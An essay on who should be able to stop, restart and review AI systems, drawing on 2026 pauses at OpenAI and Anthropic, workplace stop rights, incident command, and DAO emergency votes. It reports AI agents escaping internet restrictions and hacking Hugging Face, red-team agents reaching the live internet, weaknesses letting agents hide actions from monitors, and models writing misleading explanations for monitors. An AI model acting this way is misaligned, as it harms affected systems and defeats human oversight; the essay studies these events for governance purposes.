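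A month after OpenAI published the rule, its staff took much longer to stop a training run. On 20 September an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Staff received an alert within 15 minutes, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*. They stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it.

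It is unclear whether this alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule to apply. A faster switch would probably not have helped much, because the staff seem to have lost most of the time before anyone gave the order to stop. Giving more people the right to stop the job might not have helped either, if each had assumed that somebody else was handling the alert. A company should name one person on duty who must act, and let the others stop the job too.

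Clubic reported that OpenAI's monitoring software can, in serious cases, halt an experiment without waiting for a human. No independent organisation has published a check of the system or its 35-second limit. A company that lets software stop a job on suspicion has little reason to deny a trained engineer the right to do the same.

### The pauses of July to October 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work for days or weeks, mostly after their models had accessed computer systems they should not have. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

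OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier problem with a model for long tasks. In August, OpenAI announced restrictions on Astra, a then unreleased model that might have had critical hacking abilities, and said it was pausing internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. The table also includes reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks.

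| Who announced it, and when | What the company paused | Condition for resuming | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 July | Staff access to a model for long tasks | New tests, monitoring and user controls | Limited access resumed by the time of the announcement |
| OpenAI, August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Each job must meet the controls | Many jobs were still on hold on 18 August |
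| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Safer research systems and wider monitoring | Training had resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence from smaller runs that the model behaves as intended and the safeguards work | The run was still on hold that day |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Hacking tests of unreleased models, by outside partners and briefly by its own staff | New safeguards, and agreed practices for partners | Both kinds of test had resumed |
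| Anthropic, 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks, for several weeks | New monitoring, and manual review of some tasks | Most training had resumed, but some tasks were still on hold |
| OpenAI, late September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Proof that it had closed the gap in its internet restrictions, and further attempts to break its defences | Training resumed on 1 October |

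Most of these conditions require evidence, so a panel could have judged whether the company had met them. None of the announcements mentions a staff vote or requires staff consent. Employees took part through their jobs, for example by answering alerts, repairing systems or reviewing training tasks. Many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders also signed a public letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development, but signing it gave them no formal role in a restart.

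In September, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Experts who had seen the results could reasonably have disagreed about whether that was enough, because the next model might have been able to exploit a more difficult route.

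Outsiders had no chance to object before training resumed, because OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October. The day before, METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company could require outside verification before restarting, at least for the most important repairs.

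A pause does not leave all of a company's computers idle. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing capacity it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. The paused project still falls behind, and its researchers may consider the substitute work much less valuable, but an extra week for outside review loses the company less than a week of computing.

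### Who could agree to a restart

The September pause lasted 11 days, long enough for a panel to read a report on the repairs, question the engineers and vote. A good panel for the email assistant might include a security specialist, the engineer who stopped it, an outside evaluator and somebody who understands what customers lose while it is off. The people who repaired the assistant should explain their work, but others should approve it too.

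The panel should be stricter than it was before launch. The earlier rule that two objections out of five should block a release was based on only 5% of models being unsafe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the repair after the leak has not worked. With one objection and four approvals, the odds that the assistant is unsafe are then 1 to 64. If a false release is still 100 times as bad as a false stop, that single objection should keep the assistant off. If all five reviewers approve, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024 and the company can restart it. This calculation again assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, so they should not all rely on the repair team's tests.

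All of a company's staff could also vote within 11 days, but it would not be safe to show most of them the details of an unrepaired weakness. The company could instead ask them a narrower question, such as how much disruption to their own work they would accept for stricter monitoring.

A restart also seldom happens all at once. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its research jobs individually, and some resumed sooner than others. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because new ones were arriving faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and required every repaired task to pass a new review before returning to training. Since a panel could not sensibly vote on each task, it could approve the standard tasks must meet, decide on the largest or riskiest restarts itself, and leave the rest to trained reviewers.

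Slow restarts make people less willing to stop anything. Suppose 200 people can stop the assistant, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so by mistake on any given day. A false stop would then happen about every five days. If the company can restart the assistant in half an hour, the assistant is off less than half a percent of the time, but if every restart takes a three-day vote, it is off more than a third of the time. Managers would soon remove most of those 200 people's right to stop the assistant, or discourage them from using it.

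The company therefore needs a quick way to restart after a false alarm, and should keep the panel for cases where the alarm was real or nobody can tell. But then the easiest way to avoid the panel is to call an alarm false. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed its automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training longer than they should have been. It is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

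OpenAI's safeguards for long tasks have a similar weakness. OpenAI explained that the monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may then continue if the monitor was wrong. This is convenient because the user often knows best what the model is supposed to do, but the user also wants the task finished. For a serious warning, a second person who doesn't need the result should agree that the alarm was false, and both should record their reasons. The company could later recheck a random sample of these decisions.

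### Stop rights in other workplaces

Workers in some other industries already have stop rights, and the rules usually specify who can restart the work.

| Where | Who can stop the work | When | Who can restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | A safety representative | A job poses an immediate and serious danger to life or health, and the employer does not fix it | The employer, once the work environment authority has ruled and any danger has gone |
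| Ontario, Canada | Two trained members of the workplace safety committee, one for management and one for the workers | Both find a breach of safety law so dangerous that delay could seriously endanger a worker | The two members together, or a government inspector |
| Toyota factories | A worker on the assembly line, by calling for help | The worker notices a fault and the team leader cannot clear it in time | The team leader, after dealing with the fault |

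Under Sweden's Work Environment Act, the representative must normally raise the danger with the employer first. If the employer does not fix it immediately, the representative can halt the work until the authority decides. An employer who disagrees with the stop has to persuade an inspector rather than the representative's manager. The inspector has no customer deadlines to meet, and so has less reason to let dangerous work continue.

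Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act normally requires both members to agree before they can order a stop. This keeps either side from using the power alone, but it can also delay a justified stop. If they disagree, either can ask an inspector to investigate. Individual workers also have a separate right to refuse work they believe is dangerous. A company that copied the joint rule for the email assistant would lose time while the engineer on duty woke a manager. Ontario also lets the same two people jointly lift the order, and that rule would be a better model for a restart.

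At Toyota, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord or presses a button, and a team leader comes to help. The line usually keeps moving at first, but it stops if the leader cannot fix the problem before the car reaches a set point. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similar, in that work continues during a short check and then stops unless someone has resolved the alarm. This approach suits a loose bolt better than a leak of private messages, because the car stays in the factory while the leader checks it. The engineer should stop the email assistant before investigating the alarm.

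A factory worker who stops an unsafe machine may be protecting her own hands, but an engineer who stops a model is usually protecting strangers and delaying her own project. She may also have to infer the danger from a log instead of seeing it directly. Engineers with a right to stop a model may therefore use it too little, and a company should worry about this at least as much as about false stops.

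### Misuse, and protection for the person who stops

Employees could also misuse the right to stop a model. During a pay dispute, engineers could halt a profitable service on the pretext of safety. An employee who opposed a military customer might stop that customer's model while leaving identical models running elsewhere. These could be legitimate protests, but they would not be safety stops. Frequent misuse would make managers doubt real warnings.

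Ontario's law lets an employer, worker or union complain to the province's labour relations board if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a committee member used the power recklessly or in bad faith, or recklessly failed to use it. An AI developer could adopt the same standard. It should not punish an engineer who honestly misread a log, but it could take the right away from someone who invented a warning. Someone outside the engineer's chain of command should decide whether the mistake was honest. A quick restart after a false alarm also makes misuse less tempting, because the stop would end before it gave anyone much bargaining power.

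A person who stops a model needs stronger protection than a promise that nobody will mind. Swedish law frees safety representatives from liability for damage caused by a stop, and the US Navy did not punish sailors on its aircraft carriers for mistaken stops. An engineer who has interrupted an expensive training run will want to know how the last person who did so was treated.

A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such protection is to enforce. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. They said the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues. OpenAI denied this and said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information,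 according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Nothing indicates that any of them had stopped a model, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

The same uncertainty would arise if a company dismissed an engineer months after she halted a training run. The company could give another reason, which might be true. A rule against retaliation would be more convincing if an outside reviewer had to examine any dismissal within, say, a year of a stop. The reviewer would need access to the relevant records, including confidential ones, because the two sides would be arguing about them.

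### When stopping does harm

The case for letting many people stop a model depends on a stop doing little harm. Suppose a hospital relies on a model at night to warn doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. If an hour without the model is half as bad as an hour with a faulty one, an engineer should stop it only when the chance of a real fault is above 50%, compared with 1% for the email assistant. An engineer at the AI developer may not know whether the hospital has enough pharmacists on duty to manage without the model.

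A hospital that uses a model should agree in advance with the developer on what happens when the model fails. The developer might switch to an older model or turn off only the faulty function while the hospital moves to manual checks. Doctors should be able to stop using the model for their own patients whenever they distrust it. But only a few people on duty, who know which customers depend on the model, should be able to switch it off for every hospital at once. A staff vote would be too slow, because patients could be harmed while it was being held.

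Anthropic had to stop two models abruptly on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for all customers.

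The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that less capable models could find the same weaknesses, but it complied. Its other models remained available, so many customers had a substitute. Mythos 5 was harder to replace. It had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had offered it only to trusted partners for cyber defence, as InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) explained. Those partners lost a defensive tool, while attackers could still use their own tools. It is unclear how much harm this did.

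Restarting took much longer than stopping. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for selected US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a stronger filter, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*.

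Two weeks would have been enough time to ask the defenders what they were losing and the security specialists how dangerous the bypass was. A restart panel should hear from both. If it hears only about the fault, it may keep a useful model off for too long, because it won't hear from the people harmed by the model's absence. The company should also set a date for the panel's first decision and repeat the review if the model stays off. Otherwise, one person's emergency stop could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

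## Responding to an incident

Stopping the email assistant at two in the morning ends the leak, but by then a stranger already has some customers' messages. The company still has to identify those customers, warn them and work out what went wrong. Much of this takes days or weeks, so other people have time to take part, though they can help far more with some of these tasks than with others.

### Five steps

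An incident response has roughly five steps, which often overlap. The times below are rough estimates for the email assistant.

| Step | What the company has to do | Time | Who could usefully take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice that something is wrong | Minutes if monitoring works, weeks if nobody follows up a warning | Anyone who sees a sign of trouble |
| Containment | Stop the leak and preserve the logs | Minutes to hours | The engineer on duty and the people she calls |
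| Diagnosis | Find the cause and everyone affected | Hours to weeks | Engineers, security specialists, outside investigators |
| Notification | Warn customers and report to the authorities | Hours for a first warning, days for a fuller report | A few people who know the facts and the law |
| Review | Explain the failure and decide what to change | Weeks to months | Staff, outside experts, people the leak affected |

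A developer should send the first warning without waiting to diagnose the incident, because a customer who hears on the first day that her password was in a leaked email can change it.

The law limits how long developers can delay reporting some incidents. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice commit to sending a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but only 24 hours to alert an authority such as the police if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. A panel would have time to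 advise on the wording of a 15-day report, but nobody should vote on whether to send a report that the law requires.

In the published summary of its incident plan, OpenAI promises to meet the legal deadlines and sets no shorter ones. The last step is optional, because the company "may" hold a retrospective "if needed". Giving employees a say in this step would do little harm, since a review is not urgent, and the managers whose decisions it would examine should not decide alone that it is unnecessary. For example, the company could be obliged to hold a review if 50 employees asked for one.

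### One commander at a fire

Fire services organise the urgent steps with a standard method called the incident command system. Americans designed it for fighting wildfires, and city fire services adopted it in the 1980s, according to Firehouse's *Introduction to Incident Management System*. Other agencies have since used it for hurricanes, the 2002 Winter Olympics and a meningitis outbreak.

One person, the incident commander, is in charge at any moment. Under the commander, an operations section fights the fire, a planning section tracks what is happening and what may happen next, a logistics section finds people and equipment, and a finance section handles costs and paperwork. At a small fire, the commander may do all of this alone. The first officer to arrive usually takes command. If the fire grows, that officer briefs a better-qualified officer and formally hands over command.

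If an alarm sounded at an AI developer, the engineer on duty would take command. She might ask one colleague to copy the logs and another to draft a message to customers. If a security manager joined the call later, she would tell him what she had done, and he would say aloud that he was taking over so that everyone on the call knew whose orders to follow.

Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, studied a fire department's use of the system and found three reasons why it was flexible despite its strict ranks and roles, which might seem too rigid for an event that nobody has seen before. Officers could rapidly change the structure by adding roles, moving people between them, or starting again when a plan failed. Firefighters could depart from a routine if this served the commander's aims and did not endanger others. The department also worked hard to keep a shared picture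 of the event, so that someone who improvised knew what everyone else was doing.

Someone could also take on authority without a change of rank. A firefighter who understood a particular chemical might in practice decide whether a crew could enter a building, while the commander remained formally in charge. Similarly, the engineer who reads Portuguese could direct the search through the assistant's logs even if she is the most junior person on the call.

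Bigley and Roberts studied a single department, so they could explain how its members made the system work but not show that it saves more lives than another arrangement would. A city fire crew also responds to fires all the time and drills between them. An AI developer that copied the organisation chart without the practice would probably benefit much less.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. These dates come from a Reuters report summarised in Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. Hugging Face corrected its own account more than once, as Dubach described in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

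| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the intrusion ended |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face published a first notice | 3 |
| 21 July | OpenAI published its first statement | 8 |
| 27 July | Hugging Face published a detailed timeline | 14 |
| 29 July | OpenAI named its outside advisers | 16 |
| 30 July | Hugging Face corrected what it had said about other organisations | 17 |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report | 44 |

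Detection was the slowest of the urgent steps. Reuters reported that OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until several days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report showed that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks, when its models were already breaking out of their testing environments.

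A vote could not have helped in July because no one had noticed the attack yet. Involving more people in the weeks before might have helped. OpenAI could have sent a weekly list of unexplained warnings to cleared staff outside the testing team and let any of them demand a written answer. One person should still be responsible for closing every item.

In its short first notice, Hugging Face disclosed access to a limited set of internal data and to service credentials, the keys that programs use to log in to each other. It said it was still assessing the effects on customers and partners. Dubach thought this was the right level of certainty for a first notice, and he seems to be right. The detailed timeline took another 11 days, and even then Hugging Face had to correct the length of the attack and its description of the data, and clarify that the maintainers of ExploitGym had not taken part.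 If a large group had insisted on agreeing on the full story first, customers would have waited two weeks for an account that still contained mistakes.

The review was slow enough for many people to take part. By 29 July, OpenAI was working with advisers including CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of what the models had done, and with METR and Redwood Research on a separate assessment of the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the work. Without delaying anything urgent, OpenAI's employees could also have voted on which questions the review should answer, such as why nobody had acted on the earlier warnings, and Hugging Face, as the victim, could have chosen one of the investigators.

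### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was slow to notify the Australian government about access to an online portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The company learned of the access in August 2026 and told the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. It may have needed some of that time to establish the facts, but it could have sent a two-sentence notice sooner, so that the people running the service could start checking their own logs.

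A staff vote would have made the delay longer. A fixed deadline, with one officer responsible for meeting it, would have been more useful. The company could add a safeguard similar to a stop right. If the officer has not told the owner of the affected system within 72 hours, any member of the response team could then send the owner a short, prewritten notice. The notice should be private, because a public one could help attackers. If the notice is mistaken, the owner will have wasted some time on checks.

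### The Tumbler Ridge account

The hardest of the three cases began in June 2025, when an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some saw a possible real threat and wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the posts met the standard for involving the police. Leaders decided not to tell the authorities, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relayed the Journal's reporting, and OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. Police identified the user as the suspect.

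According to The Standard, OpenAI replied that the account had not met its threshold for a referral and that the company had contacted the police itself after the attack. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter in April. Accounts differ on who decided not to alert the police beforehand. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) attributed the decision to the group of employees, not to leaders above them. Lawsuits filed later claim that employees recommended alerting the police and that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. In September, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported that British Columbia is also suing the company in California for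 failing to warn the police.

Almost eight months passed between the flag and the attack, but nobody could have known that in June 2025, so the employees had to treat the matter as urgent. Even so, a dozen people who have already discussed a case can vote in a few minutes. They could have sent leaders the vote count and each person's reasons, and leaders who disagreed could have written down why. Such a record, if the company kept it, would now settle much of the dispute about who overruled whom.

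Giving each reviewer the right to call the police would be a poor solution. Suppose each of twelve reviewers recommends a report for 80% of dangerous users and 20% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If one recommendation were enough, the company would report 93% of the harmless users whose cases reached the reviewers. If seven were required, it would report 0.4% of the harmless users and still report 98% of the dangerous ones. Real reviewers would do considerably worse because they all read the same messages, so their errors would not be independent.

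A mistaken report to the police also does more harm than mistakenly stopping the email assistant. It can bring armed officers to the door of someone who was writing a story, and that harm can't be undone by restarting a system. OpenAI gave privacy and the distress of an unnecessary police visit as reasons for its high threshold. But the police can add evidence that the company doesn't have. In this case, officers had visited the user's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms, according to Financial Express. OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know about this history, and the police were unaware of the messages. A company that waits until its own evidence is conclusive will miss cases that would have been alarming when combined with what the police knew.

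Financial Express gave OpenAI's threshold as "a credible and imminent risk" of serious physical harm to others, while The Standard quoted a "credible or imminent plan". The difference matters because a credible plan for an attack months away would meet the second standard but not the first. Members of the public could help choose between them, since they face both the loss of privacy and the danger, and they wouldn't need to read anyone's messages to do so.

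Individual cases should stay with a small group. Putting them to a vote of all staff would expose one person's most private conversations to thousands of people, few of whom know anything about threats of violence. The group's recommendation should go to someone whose job does not include protecting the company's image. This rule would be sensible whether or not the claims about the global affairs team are true.

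### When token holders vote on an emergency

Some software projects that run on blockchains have held votes on how to respond to emergencies. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. Each project's programs hold and move money automatically, and people who own the project's tokens vote on changes to those programs, usually with one vote per token. Such a project is often called a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO).

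Compound is a project for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency that rewards its users with a token called COMP. On 29 September 2021, an update approved by its voters introduced a fault that let some users claim far more COMP than they were due. No company or officer could simply switch the rewards off. Blockworks reported that any repair would take at least seven days because it had to go through review, voting and a compulsory delay. Compound (2021) published the votes in its newsletter.

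| Proposal | Purpose | Votes for and against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | Change how rewards are distributed | 729,781 to 0 | Took effect on 29 September and introduced the fault |
| 63 | Suspend the rewards for a time | 1,045,810 to 162,221 | The proposer cancelled it on 6 October |
| 64 | Repair the fault | 1,037,107 to 0 | Took effect on 8 October |

Somebody proposed the suspension within hours of the discovery, but the repair took nine days. By mid-October, users had returned about 163,000 wrongly claimed COMP, and roughly 200,000 more were still missing. One person with the authority to order a suspension could have prevented much of that loss.

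The unanimous token vote for an update with a serious mistake in its code is at least as worrying as the delay. The voters made another correlated error, probably because few of them had checked the code and the rest relied on those who had.

The delay, which exists to stop anyone from rushing harmful code through, did have some value. During it, people worked out that the suspension would have broken other services that depended on claiming COMP, so its proposer withdrew it even though it had won the vote. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, did not accept that the episode cast doubt on decentralised finance. Afterwards Tally, a newsletter on this kind of voting, discussed two ways to respond faster. A project could give a small group emergency powers, as Compound's competitor Aave had done, or it could hold quicker votes that need a larger majority.

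Beanstalk, another project, already allowed a two-thirds majority to put an emergency proposal into effect after 24 hours. In April 2022 an attacker submitted two proposals that would send the project's money to the attacker's account. The attacker then used a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, to get enough votes to pass them. Schneier (2022), in *Clever Cryptocurrency Theft*, put the transfer at $182 million. The attacker kept about $76 million, according to Halborn's *Explained*. Beanstalk offered a $1.8 million reward for the return of 90% of the money, as Morris (2022) reported in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*.

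Here, one borrower could supply the two-thirds majority that is meant to show broad agreement. A project can prevent this by counting only the tokens people held before voting began. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, records everyone's holdings three days after a formal proposal appears and then opens the vote.

### Arbitrum's elected council

Arbitrum's token holders elect a twelve-member Security Council to handle emergencies. Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* lets any nine members change the network's software without delay, whereas an ordinary vote to change it takes at least 42 days. Members may use this power only in a true security emergency, and must afterwards publish a full report explaining what they did and why it was justified.

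Token holders elect six members of Arbitrum's Security Council each year for two-year terms. In 2026 they moved from two elections a year to one, partly because voters and candidates were tired of elections, according to *Ratification of Security Council Election Process Improvements* (Arbitrum DAO, 2026). Token holders can also vote to limit or abolish the council's powers. Removing a member early is harder, because it takes either nine council members or five-sixths of the votes cast by token holders, with a minimum turnout. Members should live in different time zones, be reachable in an emergency and take part in drills, according to Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council Members*.

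The council used its emergency power in April 2026. Over the weekend of 18 and 19 April, a thief took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, another project, and moved some of it onto Arbitrum. Late on 20 April, US Eastern time, the council froze 30,766 ether (Ethereum's currency) then worth about $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026) reported that the council acted with information from law enforcement about the thief's identity. An ordinary vote would have given the thief weeks to move the money.

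Arbitrum's Security Council froze the stolen money by briefly changing a program so that the council could issue a transaction in the name of the thief's account. It moved the money with that transaction, then restored the original program. Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains these steps but hardly discusses why they were justified. Most people who replied praised the council's speed. Several were uneasy that nine people could act in the name of any account, and asked for written rules on when the council may do this, who may request it and how soon a vote must follow.

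The council left the decision on releasing the money to token holders. A proposal appeared on 25 April, and a preliminary vote in May was 91% in favour of using the money to help the theft's victims. A court order of 1 May restricted any transfer because people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea claimed the money, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). The court later allowed a binding vote to go ahead. Arbitrum DAO's *Roundup of Active/Upcoming Votes* (2026) listed the vote as closing on 28 May, 38 days after the freeze. In Arbitrum DAO's *Approve Release of Frozen ETH*, one voter who supported the release asked for a standing policy on frozen money.

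This resembles the division between stopping the email assistant and restarting it. It has the same drawback, because the victims went without their money while others debated, voted and went to court.

### How far a company can copy this

Token votes resemble shareholder votes more than staff votes. People with more money have more votes, and in Beanstalk's case someone could borrow them, whereas each employee has a single vote that nobody can borrow. An online public vote would be easier to manipulate than a staff vote because one person might register many times, so the organiser would have to check identities.

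A company would have Compound's problem only if it adopted a binding rule requiring a vote before anyone could act in an emergency. Companies don't need such a rule, because they can let an engineer or incident commander act first and give voters a say in the review afterward.

Nine approvals would also be too many for containment. If each of twelve people has an 80% chance of answering a call at two in the morning, the chance that at least nine answer is about 79%, and some of those who answer may disagree. At least one person will almost certainly answer. Arbitrum has a reason to require nine approvals, since its council can rewrite the software that controls other people's money. A group with less power can require fewer. The Ethereum Name Service, a project that gives readable names to blockchain accounts, lets any four of eight council members act, but they can only cancel a malicious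 proposal, according to ENS DAO. An engineer who can only stop the email assistant should not need anyone's approval, while a decision to read customers' messages during an investigation might reasonably need two or three people.

The report after an incident is harder for an AI developer to copy. Transactions on a blockchain are public, so Arbitrum's token holders could trace the stolen money and check what the council had done with it. Employees reading a report on an AI incident would usually see only what the company chose to show them. An outside investigator with access to the logs would have to confirm the report before a vote on it meant much.

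Arbitrum's council members also do not work for a chief executive who can dismiss them. An engineer who leads an incident response and then criticises management in the review may worry about losing her job. A company that asked staff to elect some of its reviewers would have to protect them similarly, for instance by letting only the board or a large majority of staff remove them before their term ended.

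## Employees as voters

How much an employee vote could improve a safety decision depends on what the employees know, what they want, and whether they can make the company act on the result.

### Firms and states

The political scientist Robert Dahl made the best-known argument for workplace democracy in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985). He argued that whatever justifies democracy in a state also justifies it in a firm, because both make rules their members must obey. Citizens may vote without knowing how to run a ministry, since most adults can judge their own interests well enough and choose experts to do the work. Dahl thought employees could choose managers in the same way.

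Critics reply that unhappy employees can leave, and that a firm belongs to its shareholders. Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras answered such objections in *In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (2016). They argue that leaving a job, like leaving a country, can be hard, and that shareholders own shares in a firm rather than the firm itself. An AI engineer on a work visa who resigns may also have to leave the country.

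The legal scholar Henry Hansmann raised a more practical objection in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), where he counted voting among the costs of owning a firm. Shareholders have little to argue about because nearly all of them want their shares to be worth more, but employees with different jobs, ages and prospects want different things. They may spend a long time bargaining, or a majority may choose something that benefits it slightly and harms everyone else a great deal. Hansmann argued that employee ownership works best where the owners do similar work, as the partners in a law firm do.

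An AI developer employs researchers, salespeople, recruiters and lawyers, whose interests may differ too much for full employee control to work well. A vote on a single safety question would be much easier to run. But staff who agree easily because they do the same work aren't ideal voters, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

Dahl's argument also fits decisions about working hours and dismissals better than decisions about releases, because it supports giving employees a say over the rules they live under, and a release mostly affects people outside the company. Suppose a release would earn each of 5,000 employees $20,000 and do $1 billion of damage, spread evenly over 100 million people. An employee who is also one of the 100 million gains $20,000 and loses $10. If all the employees vote in their own interest, they approve the release unanimously, even though the damage is ten times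 their combined gain.

The chief executive has the same conflict of interest as employees, usually with far more shares, so a staff vote could still be an improvement. But employees can't claim a right to decide on the grounds of self-government. The case for letting them vote on safety has to be that they would notice, or refuse to accept, dangers that management would let through.

### What staff know

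There is some reason to believe this. The people who spoke to Mills in November described unreleased models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the humans monitoring them. An engineer who has watched the tests would realise how much the final scores depend on the model's honesty, but an executive who reads only the scores might not.

Mills also described a debate about whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the companies. If that happened, customers and most independent researchers would never try the models. Employees would be almost the only people with experience of how the models behave, so asking them regularly would matter more.

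The Brookings essay *Researchers United?* argues more broadly that staff may spot flaws sooner than leaders because they have less pride at stake in changing their minds, less reason to maximise the share price at all costs, and more varied backgrounds. This is plausible, but the author, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, relied partly on private conversations with people at AI companies, who might be inclined to agree.

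Employees of the same company also vary widely in what they know. Anthropic promises unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, which is less than 4% of the roughly 5,600 people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn in July. The others still know some things that matter. A recruiter, for instance, knows how long the safety team's vacancies have been open, but she can't judge from that whether a safeguard works.

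### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors said he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal, also signed. By the following Wednesday, Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

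The Brookings essay treats the episode as proof of how much power AI researchers have. The researchers had no vote, and the board had full legal authority for its decision. The directors gave way because a company without staff would have been worth very little.

One can read the OpenAI staff's opposition to Altman's removal as a useful check on the board. On this reading, four people had removed the head of an important company without a convincing explanation, and those who knew the company best thought it was a serious mistake. OpenAI later hired an outside law firm to review the decision. The firm found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. This supports the staff to some extent, although the new board oversaw the review.

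The employees' support for Altman can also be read as a financial interest overriding the board's check on the company. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's valuation earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. For many employees, his return may have been worth more than several years' salary.

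The same person could have had both motives, and the letter doesn't distinguish between them. The seven hundred signatures are much weaker evidence than seven hundred independent judgements, because employees signed in front of their colleagues, Microsoft's offer made the threat low-risk, and nearly everyone was relying on the same few statements. An executive had told them in a memo that the dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to the company's safety practices. Staff complained in their letter that the board had never given them written evidence. Helen Toner, one of the former directors, did not say publicly until 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes.

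A secret ballot a week later, with written reasons from the board and a reply from Altman, would have been more informative. The result might have been the same, but the directors could have learned whether the staff rejected their reasons or had never heard them.

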